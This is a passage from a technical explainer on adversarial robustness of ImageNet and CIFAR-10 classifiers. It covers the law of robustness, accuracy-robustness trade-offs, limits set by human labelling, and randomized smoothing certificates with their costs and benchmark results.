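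$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

With 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, a network with 1,000 weights has a Lipschitz constant of at least about 10, and lowering it to about 1 takes 100,000 weights.

In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ gives nearly the same output on almost all typical inputs, a property called isoperimetry. The chance that such a function matches $n$ noisy labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which means $L$ must be at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

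Bubeck and Sellke then applied the law to real images, in a passage they call highly speculative. For MNIST, with 60,000 images and an assumed effective dimension of 15 to 150, it predicts that a robust network needs 1 to 10 million weights. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 weights and kept rising up to about 3 million, so the prediction is too high but not unreasonable. For ImageNet, they assumed 14 million images and an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. The law then predicts 10 to 100 billion weights, while the largest robust networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

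That estimate is very sensitive to its inputs. Using the size of the standard training set, 1.28 million images, lowers the requirement to roughly 1 to 9 billion weights. AdvXL's largest network has about a billion, which is at the bottom of that range. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a measurement that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at only about 40. With 1.28 million images, this would require about 50 million weights, fewer than the robust transformers of 2023 already had. They warn that such measurements may not give the right dimension for their law, but nobody knows the right one.

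A small constant also weakens the proved bound, which *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates with a factor of 1/512. Because the number of weights is under a square root, this factor divides the proven minimum by 512², or about 262,000. With Bubeck and Sellke's ImageNet figures, the theorem then rules out only networks with fewer than about 400,000 weights. Estimates in the billions assume that the true constant is close to one, which the MNIST comparison makes plausible but does not prove.

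The law also concerns L2 smoothness and the fit to training data, while the leaderboards measure L-infinity robustness on test images. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops some of the assumptions about the data but does not remove this mismatch. The size the law gives is necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Wang and colleagues' runs fit the idea that size helps only with more data, since their larger network gained almost nothing over a smaller one until both trained on the larger ImageNet-21K.

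### A conflict between robustness and accuracy

More data and larger networks would not help if the most accurate classifier were itself fragile. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example where it is. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is tiny.

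With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, each weak feature alone predicts the label barely better than chance. Their average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore rely on the weak features, because their average is more accurate than the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can move the mean of this average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. A change of 0.06 can't flip the sign of the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without an attack.

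No classifier can have both 99% accuracy and high robustness here. After the attack, a typical +1 example has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that look like class −1. The same combination occurs without an attack in the 5% of −1 examples whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can misclassify at most a fifth of those examples, so it must answer −1 on at least four fifths of such inputs. It therefore classifies at most a fifth of the attacked +1 examples correctly, so its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. By the same reasoning, a classifier with 96% clean accuracy has a robust accuracy of at most 76%.

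Some evidence from ImageNet classifiers also suggests a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, a 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet models, fits a curve on which raising accuracy from 70% to 80% roughly halves the L-infinity change needed to fool the network. Over the following years, however, clean and robust accuracy on ImageNet rose together as data and networks improved. This shows that the relationship between the two is not fixed, but it doesn't refute the trade-off, since a better training recipe can raise both while adversarial training still lowers accuracy somewhat under any one recipe.

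Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the weak features in actual photographs. They took each training image, chose a new class at random, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog to any person. They then trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% for networks trained on the original data.

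The network could only have learned this from the small alterations, so they must contain patterns that predict the class. In a harder version, Ilyas and colleagues gave all images of a class the same new label, so that every dog became a cat, for example, and anything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%. Networks trained on similar data pick up similar fragile patterns, which also helps explain why one adversarial example often fools several networks, as Szegedy and colleagues had noticed.

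Sceptics tested the result in an online discussion and ended up replicating and extending much of it, according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, a philosophical study from 2020. They also found limits. One respondent showed that a little of the accuracy with random labels could come from robust features leaking into the alterations. Another built adversarial examples that do not exploit predictive patterns at all, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that fragile features are not the only cause. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that patterns useful for one kind of training may not be useful for others, and proposes judging usefulness across several kinds. The experiments do establish that training a network only for accuracy rewards the use of fragile patterns. They do not show that a robust network must lose accuracy by giving these patterns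 up, and Ilyas and colleagues describe a setting where it need not.

Yang and colleagues argue that it need not on real images either. They measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest image of a different class:

| Image set | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
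| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

These measurements exclude a few duplicated or very noisy images. In every row, the classes lie more than twice the budget apart, so the balls around images of different classes never overlap. The Restricted ImageNet distance of 0.180 is also far more than twice the standard budget of 4/255 (0.016).

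If the classes are this far apart, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input is perfect. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 0.180 from any other, and an attack of size 0.016 can change each distance by at most 0.016, so its own class remains the nearest. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the classes overlap, and the attack has to be large enough to move the weak features the whole distance between the class means. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods and not from the images.

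The separation condition that Yang and colleagues measured is less demanding than it sounds. An L-infinity distance of 0.180 means only that two pictures differ by 46 brightness steps in at least one of 150,528 values, and nearly any two different photographs do. The perfect classifier also needs to know every possible image of each class. Prach and Lampert's construction satisfies the same condition, so a perfectly robust classifier is guaranteed to exist, but no method can find it from a realistic amount of data. Yang and colleagues therefore have a good argument that the trade-off is avoidable, but their result does not show how much data or computation avoiding it would take.

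Their experiments suggest that better training recovers part of the lost accuracy. On SVHN, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised one robust method's accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41% and its clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%. On CIFAR-10 the gains were smaller, and two other methods lost a little robustness. The scores under attack come from a ten-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

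### A ceiling in the test itself

On some attacked images, the original label may no longer be right. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, came to this possibility by asking how far adversarial training on CIFAR-10 could go with unlimited resources. They trained eight networks, with between 6 and 316 million weights, on five amounts of synthetic images, from 5 to 100 million. They repeated this with image generators of different quality, then fitted a formula to the resulting losses. For synthetic images as good as real ones, it is

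$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the runs. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the data grow. The last does not shrink, and when Bartoldson and colleagues converted it into accuracy, it put the ceiling near 90%.

The formula was a good guide to training. It suggested that the previous record holder had used too large a network on too few images, and correcting this produced the 73.71% classifier that leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list. The ceiling is a much longer extrapolation, from networks with accuracies in the low seventies to networks trained with far more computing than anyone has tried. Training a network to match human accuracy would take an estimated $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.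 The formula's constant term also presupposes that some minimum error exists, although the data determine its size.

To understand the remaining errors, the researchers examined the 2,629 test images that their best classifier got wrong under AutoAttack. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images, and the three then labelled the unaltered versions. The researchers' accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked images. If they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy is 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the attacked images correctly, which gives 85.31% overall on the same assumption.

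Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the classifier and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, which suggests that the attack had changed what the image appeared to show. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Removing the invalid images raises the classifier's score to 79.49% and the human score to 96.46%, leaving a 17-point gap. Invalid images therefore account for a substantial part of the classifier's shortfall from 100%, but most of it comes from errors on valid images.

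The human figure comes from only three researchers, who knew what the study was about. It also depends on which network the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones, so attacking a better classifier might produce more invalid images and lower both the human score and the classifier's. Both figures are about 90%, which is suggestive, but the match may be partly luck.

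The 90% figure cannot be assumed to hold for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, twice the 4/255 used for ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so altering a few dozen pixels can turn a blurred horse into something else. ImageNet photographs are larger and show far more detail, so changing their content within 4/255 is presumably harder. However, the earlier work found that small L2 changes to ImageNet photographs can mislead people too. Bartoldson and colleagues leave the extent of the problem on ImageNet to further study.

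### What is different about ImageNet

The table shows how much of the evidence for each explanation comes from ImageNet.

| Explanation | Tested on small images | Tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (Schmidt and colleagues; Prach and Lampert) | Added data in Wang and colleagues' runs, with modest gains |
| Too few weights | MNIST, by comparison with earlier results (Bubeck and Sellke) | A rough estimate, plus Wang and colleagues' larger networks |
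| Fragile but predictive features | CIFAR-10 (Ilyas and colleagues) | Restricted ImageNet only |
| Separation between classes | MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 (Yang and colleagues) | Restricted ImageNet only |
| Attacks that change the true label | CIFAR-10, with three people and GPT-4 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | Not tested in that study |

The most obvious difference between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 is resolution. ImageNet's L-infinity budget is half of CIFAR-10's, but an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values, so the largest allowed change has an L2 length of about 6.1, compared with 1.7 on CIFAR-10. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric account of why so many dimensions are a problem. To map the region of images that a network puts in a class, they repeatedly started from random noise and changed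 it until the network confidently assigned it to that class. For ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet network, the region spread over more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, while real photographs of one class spread over about 20. For CLIP, the region for a meaningless string of letters was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

If the region of images that a network assigns to one class extends in nearly every direction, it passes close to almost every point, so any photograph is near some image that the network would call something else. Salvatore and colleagues calculated this effect for random ellipsoids in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest change that CIFAR-10's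 budget allows, so this toy model explains why higher-dimensional regions are easier to reach but not why real attacks can be so small. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions tended to have higher robust accuracy, and the researchers report similar trends on ImageNet. This correlation doesn't show that high dimension causes the lack of robustness, because making a network robust may well be what lowers the dimension of its regions.

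More pixels also help a classifier by showing more of the object, which may be why the ConvNeXt-L variant did better on larger images at the same budget. Higher resolution therefore makes ImageNet harder in some ways and easier in others, and nobody has separated the two effects.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include 120 dog breeds, and such fine distinctions may contribute to the gap in a way that Restricted ImageNet cannot show. The 2018 comparison of 18 models suggests that a network becomes more accurate on dog breeds by becoming more sensitive to small differences, and that this sensitivity lets smaller attacks succeed. The explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training the same network on the same photographs, once with the breeds merged and once with them separate, and comparing robustness.

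Ambiguous labels probably explain less of the gap. Yang and colleagues found three pairs of duplicated images with conflicting labels in Restricted ImageNet. No classifier can be right on both copies, but three pairs barely affect a score, and the organisers' own check found very few labelling errors. Classes that overlap in meaning may matter more, because when a classifier scores two acceptable labels almost equally, a small perturbation can change its answer. Even without attacks, the best ordinary classifier gets 9% of the test images wrong, so a robust accuracy above 91% would require better clean accuracy than anyone has reached.

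The compute needed for training limits both the classifiers and the research into why they fail. Bartoldson and colleagues needed hundreds of training runs to fit their formula, on images with one forty-ninth as many pixels as ImageNet's, and a single run at AdvXL's scale takes thousands of processor-days. A similar series of runs on ImageNet, varying the network and the data separately, would show whether robust accuracy there is approaching a ceiling and whether the network or the data is limiting it.

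## What does randomized smoothing guarantee?

AdvXL's 71.0% and the other robust accuracies on ImageNet are only upper bounds. For large networks and full-size photographs, researchers have mostly obtained lower bounds through randomized smoothing. This method adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs a network on each copy and takes a majority vote. A theorem guarantees that, for any network, a small change to the picture can shift the vote only slightly.

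### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, on top of it. To make a noisy copy of an image $x$, they add a separate random number to each of its values, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

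$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \Pr\big[f(x+z)=c\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose that $f$ gives class A to at least a share $p_A$ of all possible noisy copies, and gives no other class to more than a share $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ then returns A for every image at an L2 distance of less than $R$ from $x$, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

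The function $\Phi^{-1}$ takes a share and returns the point below which that share of the normal curve lies, in standard deviations from the mean. Half the curve lies below the mean, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$. Similarly, $\Phi^{-1}(0.84)\approx 1$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)\approx 2.33$. In practice, researchers assume the worst case, in which all votes that do not go to A go to one rival. Then $p_B=1-p_A$ and the formula simplifies to $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

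The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Suppose a change $\delta$ of length $d$ is added to $x$. The noisy copies of $x$ form a cloud centred on $x$, and the noisy copies of $x+\delta$ form an identical cloud centred a distance $d$ away. At least a share $p_A$ of the first cloud has the label A, and the task is to find the smallest share of the second cloud that could have that label.

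The most harmful $f$ would put the label B on points that are common in the second cloud and rare in the first. How common a point is in one cloud relative to the other depends only on how far along $\delta$ it lies. The worst possible $f$ therefore divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$ and labels everything on the near side A. For A to hold its share $p_A$ of the first cloud, the boundary must lie $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ standard deviations beyond $x$. The centre of the second cloud is $d/\sigma$ standard deviations closer to the boundary, so A keeps at least this share of it:

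$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

The top class's share of the noisy predictions stays above half as long as the length $d$ of the change to the input is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $p_A$ is its share before the change. For example, with $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is about 2.33. A change of length 1 subtracts two standard deviations, which leaves 0.33 and a share of at least 63%. The share cannot fall to 50% until the change reaches a length of about 1.16. With more than two classes, the runner-up's share can grow from $p_B$ in the same way, and $R$ is the distance at which the two shares could meet.

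The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. At $\sigma=0.5$, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has an L2 length of about $0.5\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or 194. But almost all of it is perpendicular to $\delta$, and only the part along $\delta$ enters the calculation.

The theorem makes no assumption about $f$, so smoothing works with networks of any size or design. An earlier smoothing method, PixelDP, derived its guarantee from differential privacy and gave much smaller radii for the same votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius than $R$, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer just beyond $R$. A real network need not behave like that worst case. Cohen and colleagues describe a simple classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, although the theorem certifies only a tiny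 radius for it. Certified accuracy can therefore be well below the true robustness of the smoothed classifier.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof. If $p(x)$ is the share of noisy copies of $x$ assigned to a given class, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. In the example above, this value starts at 2.33 for class A and can fall by at most 2 for each unit of distance from $x$.

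### From votes to a certificate

The shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ describe all possible noisy copies, so nobody can compute them exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. They run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate. Then they draw 100,000 fresh copies and count the candidate's votes. Reusing the first votes would overstate the lead of a class that won partly by luck. From the count they compute a lower limit on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% probability. If the limit is above one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, with the lower limit in place of $p_A$. Otherwise it abstains.

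Suppose that $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 99,100 of the 100,000 copies of a photograph get the label "fire engine". The lower limit is then just over 99%, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. No change to the photograph with an L2 length below 1.16 can alter the smoothed classifier's label. If only 80,400 copies were labeled "fire engine", the lower limit would be about 80% and the radius 0.42.

An unlucky draw of noise can produce a radius that is too large, but the chance is at most 0.1% per image. Over 1,000 certified images, at most one certificate would be false on average. Cohen and colleagues calculated a stricter certified accuracy that accounts for such errors, and on ImageNet it was almost identical to the simple count.

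The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, and the underlying network is as fragile as before. The certificate guarantees only that the predicted label is stable within the certified radius, so a misclassified image can have a large radius. Such images do not count towards certified accuracy.

Like the certification procedure, a system in use can only estimate the majority class, usually from far fewer noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays inside the certified radius cannot change the winning class, but can bring its share of the vote so close to one half that, with so few copies, the vote is inconclusive and the system gives no answer.

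The number of votes also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ votes agree, the true share may be slightly below 100%. The lowest share $p$ that is still compatible with a unanimous vote, at an error rate $\alpha$, satisfies $p^n=\alpha$, so the largest possible radius is

$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

With 100,000 votes and an error rate of 0.001, the certified radius cannot exceed $3.81\sigma$, even for a classifier that gives every image the same label and so never changes its answer. Extra votes raise this cap very slowly. At the same error rate, a radius of $2\sigma$ takes about 300 unanimous votes, $3\sigma$ about 5,100, $4\sigma$ about 218,000 and $5\sigma$ about 24 million.

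### The choice of noise level

Since the radius is proportional to $\sigma$, adding more noise looks like an easy way to get larger radii. More noise also hides more of the picture, so the network makes more mistakes and its votes are less unanimous. Cohen and colleagues trained and tested a separate ResNet-50 at each of three noise levels:

| $\sigma$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at L2 radius 0.5 | at 1 | at 2 | at 3 | Largest possible radius |
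|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% | 3.81 |

The zeros come from the cap on the radius. With $\sigma=0.25$ the classifier may well be robust at distance 1 on some photographs, but 100,000 votes are too few to prove it. Going from the smallest to the largest noise level lowers clean accuracy by 23 points and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 11 points.

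The formula contains no term for the number of pixels. High-resolution images have more values to attack, but they also tolerate more noise. Averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise and keeps most of the content, so a classifier that first shrinks the image this way can work with twice the $\sigma$. Cohen and colleagues proved that it then has twice the certified radius. However, the same visible pattern spread over twice as many pixels in each direction also has twice the L2 length, so the radius is no larger relative to the pattern.

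### Networks that can classify noisy photographs

Smoothing works poorly on a network trained without noise. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) smoothed such an ImageNet classifier with $\sigma=0.5$, and its accuracy on unaltered photographs was 0.4%. Cohen and colleagues avoided this by training their networks on noisy photographs, with the same $\sigma$ they used for certification.

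Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, in which the network is trained on noisy versions of attacked pictures. Their attack takes several noisy copies of a picture, averages the probability the network assigns to the correct label, and changes the picture to reduce this average. Cohen and colleagues had suggested a similar attack that raises the average loss on the noisy copies, but it did not work well. One likely reason is that the loss on a single copy can grow without limit, so a few copies on which the network is badly wrong can dominate the average without changing many votes.

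Adversarially training the smoothed classifier gave a certified accuracy of 56% at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues using the same ResNet-50 design, and 28% compared with 19% at radius 2. Adversarial training alone guarantees nothing, but here it makes the network's votes more unanimous, which gives larger radii under the smoothing theorem. Ordinary adversarial training of the underlying network gave noticeably worse certificates because it prepares the network for altered images without noise.

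*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a way to smooth an existing classifier without changing it. A separate network, the denoiser, removes the noise from each copy, and the existing classifier labels the result. The theorem applies to any function of the noisy picture, so it covers the denoiser and the classifier together. The denoisers of 2020 limited certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 33%.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model, a network that generates pictures by removing noise step by step. During training, a diffusion model receives mixtures of the form $\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z$, where $z$ is normal noise with standard deviation 1 and $\alpha_t$ falls as the step number $t$ rises. Dividing the mixture by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the picture plus noise of variance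 $(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$. The researchers therefore look for the step at which

$$\sigma^2=\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t},$$

scale the noisy copy to match, and ask the model for its estimate of the clean picture. They take this estimate in a single pass instead of running the hundreds of small steps that a diffusion model normally uses to generate a picture. A single pass is much cheaper, and it also gave the classifier higher accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that each further step adds fresh noise and so can only destroy information about the original.

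Carlini and colleagues (2022) used a public diffusion model with 552 million weights as the denoiser and a public classifier with 305 million weights and 88.6% clean accuracy, without training either further. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to classifiers whose training pictures are unavailable. Its denoiser is the part of a text-to-image model that sharpens small pictures into large ones. The method adapts this denoiser, and if necessary the classifier, with a few pictures that the same model generates from the class names. It improved the certified robustness of CLIP on a range of classification tasks. Popular text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion do not fit this method, because they work on a compressed version of the picture while the theorem requires noise on the pixels.

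### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy at four L2 radii, with clean accuracy in brackets where the source gives one for that result.

| Classifier | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
| Best specially trained networks, as listed by Carlini and colleagues in 2022 | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
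| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

In each row, the best noise level depends on the radius, so no single classifier achieves all the figures. The group in the middle row includes Salman and colleagues' network, which Carlini and colleagues list at 20% for radius 3. PixelDP, the first method to certify robustness on ImageNet, had 16% at radius 0.5.

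Carlini and colleagues claim better results than any earlier certified defence up to radius 2. Their comparison supports this at 0.5 and 1, but at 1.5 they report 38.1% certified accuracy, slightly less than the 39.8% of a specially trained network. At 3 they are ten points behind, perhaps partly because they drew 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image instead of 100,000, which lowers the largest certifiable radius from $3.81\sigma$ to about $3.2\sigma$. To certify radius 3 with $\sigma=1$ from 10,000 votes, at an error rate of 0.1%, no more than three votes (0.03%) may go against the winner. With 100,000 votes, about 0.1% could.

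Small differences in the table mean little. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 test images and Carlini and colleagues certified 1,000, so the sampling error is roughly three to four points either way. RobustBench does not accept randomized classifiers, so there is no common test set to correct for this.

Work from 2025 has tried to get good results at small and large radii from one classifier. The best $\sigma$ varies a great deal from picture to picture, but choosing it separately for each picture breaks the theorem, because an attacker's change could alter the choice and the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier with the original $\sigma$. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solved this by smoothing the choice as well. A first network picks a noise level by majority vote over noisy copies, and the choice cannot change within a certified radius. A second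 vote, at the chosen noise level, picks the class and has its own certified radius. The smaller of the two radii is valid for the whole system. Each vote may use half of the permitted error rate, so the total chance of a false certificate is the same as before.

The table compares Sun and colleagues' system on ImageNet with two fixed-noise versions of Carlini and colleagues' classifier and with Multiscale, an earlier method that also varies the noise. Sun and colleagues ran the fixed-noise versions themselves. All the systems use 10,000 votes.

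| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\sigma=0.5$ | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Fixed $\sigma=1$ | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% over Multiscale at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, or about 5, 7 and 3 percentage points. The plain classifier with $\sigma=0.5$ does better than dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, but the cap prevents it from certifying anything at radius 2. Dual smoothing is a useful compromise when the relevant radius is not known in advance, but it does not raise the best result at any single radius. On ImageNet, neither Sun and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues exceed the 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3%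 at radius 1 that Carlini and colleagues reported in 2022.

### Other norms

Normal noise gives L2 guarantees, and other noise distributions suit other norms. Lin and colleagues list L1 results for ImageNet networks trained on noise. The best sampling method in their comparison draws the noise for each input value uniformly from a fixed interval. It certifies 53.6% of images at an L1 radius of 0.5, 48.2% at 1, 37.7% at 2 and 30.8% at 3.

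These figures are higher at large radii than the L2 results, but a given L1 radius is less demanding than the same L2 radius, because the L1 length of a change is never smaller than its L2 length. Every L2 certificate is therefore also an L1 certificate with the same radius, so Carlini and colleagues' L2 results guarantee at least 71.1% accuracy at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 54.3% at 1. Both are higher than uniform noise achieves with the networks in Lin and colleagues' comparison, though uniform noise is ahead at an L1 radius of 3. For L-infinity, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* that the strongest smoothing guarantees come from converting L2 radii, and that the conversion shrinks them drastically on images as large as ImageNet's.

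### The cost of the votes

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics processor to certify an ImageNet photograph with 100,000 votes. At that rate, the 50,000 validation images would take about two months. A prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 votes. With that many votes, the classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ had 65% accuracy but abstained on 12% of images. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 votes and 1% with 10,000.

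The diffusion denoiser slows down every vote. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image to denoise and classify in batches of 32. Certifying one photograph with 10,000 votes would take about eight minutes if that is the time for a whole batch, or about four hours if it is the time for each noisy copy. Dual smoothing adds a second vote, which raised the time per picture on CIFAR-10 from 14.07 to 22.58 seconds.

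Several methods try to reduce the cost. Lin and colleagues compared some of them on ImageNet, with $\sigma=0.5$ and a nominal 100,000 samples:

| Method | Seconds per image | Reported certified accuracy at L2 radius 0.5 | Basis of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing | 123.5 | 45.4% | Votes on noisy copies |
| Number of votes adapted to each image | 109.9 | 41.0% | Votes on noisy copies |
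| Tighter confidence limits ("Betting CS") | 24.9 | 45.6% | Votes on noisy copies |
| Accelerated Smoothing | 6.2 | 48.1% | A second network's forecast of the vote |
| Laplace-bridged smoothing | 10.8 | 58.2% | A formula that approximates the vote |

The tighter confidence limits save about four fifths of the time with no loss of accuracy, because they use the information in each vote more efficiently. Accelerated Smoothing is faster still, but Lin and colleagues note that it has no formal guarantee. It also needs 180 to 190 hours beforehand to generate training examples for its second network.

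Laplace-bridged smoothing, which Lin and colleagues published in April 2026, runs the network once on the clean image and computes how fast its internal features change as each pixel changes. It assumes that this rate stays the same however large the noise. Under that assumption, normally distributed pixel noise produces normally distributed class scores, and a formula gives their mean and spread. A further approximation turns these into a distribution over class probabilities, and drawing 100,000 samples from it takes little computation. The share of samples in which class A has the highest probability replaces $p_A$ in Cohen and colleagues' formula.

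This does not establish the guarantee that the smoothing theorem gives. The theorem needs a lower limit on how often the network itself would label noisy copies as class A, whereas Lin and colleagues compute a lower limit on how often class A wins in their approximation. These can differ greatly. Assuming a constant rate of change is reasonable for small noise, but at $\sigma=0.5$ the noise has a length of about 194. Real votes from networks trained without noise gave 0.4% accuracy on unaltered photographs, while the reported accuracy of Laplace-bridged smoothing, which also uses a network trained without noise, is 67.0%. Lin and colleagues do prove a bound on the error of their second approximation, but it assumes that the scores vary little under noise and contains a constant of unknown size, so it cannot be used to correct the radius. The 58.2% is therefore an estimate and is not comparable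 to the certified accuracies of methods that count votes.

Even 25 seconds per image is too slow for a car or a login system. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hundreds or thousands of passes per prediction rule out real-time use, so they leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious images. The detector runs 9 to 20 times faster than smoothing on ImageNet. It guarantees that the system will reject an attacked image, so the user may get no answer where a smoothed classifier would give one. On a CIFAR-10 network, the detector rejected every attack in their tests that stayed within the perturbation budget, but it could certify only 62% to 82% of those rejections. Certifying all of them requires a valid limit on how fast the network's output can change, and for standard pretrained networks the computable limits are too loose to be useful.

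## Can predictions be certified without random sampling?

Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction by classifying thousands of noisy copies of the image and counting how often the network picks each class. Researchers can also calculate a guarantee directly from a network's weights, which removes the sampling and the small chance of a false certificate. Bound propagation computes limits on every neuron's output that hold for every image within a given distance of the original. Another method is to build a network whose scores cannot change quickly as any image changes, so that a clear lead for one class guarantees a distance within which the prediction stays the same.

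### Bound propagation on two neurons

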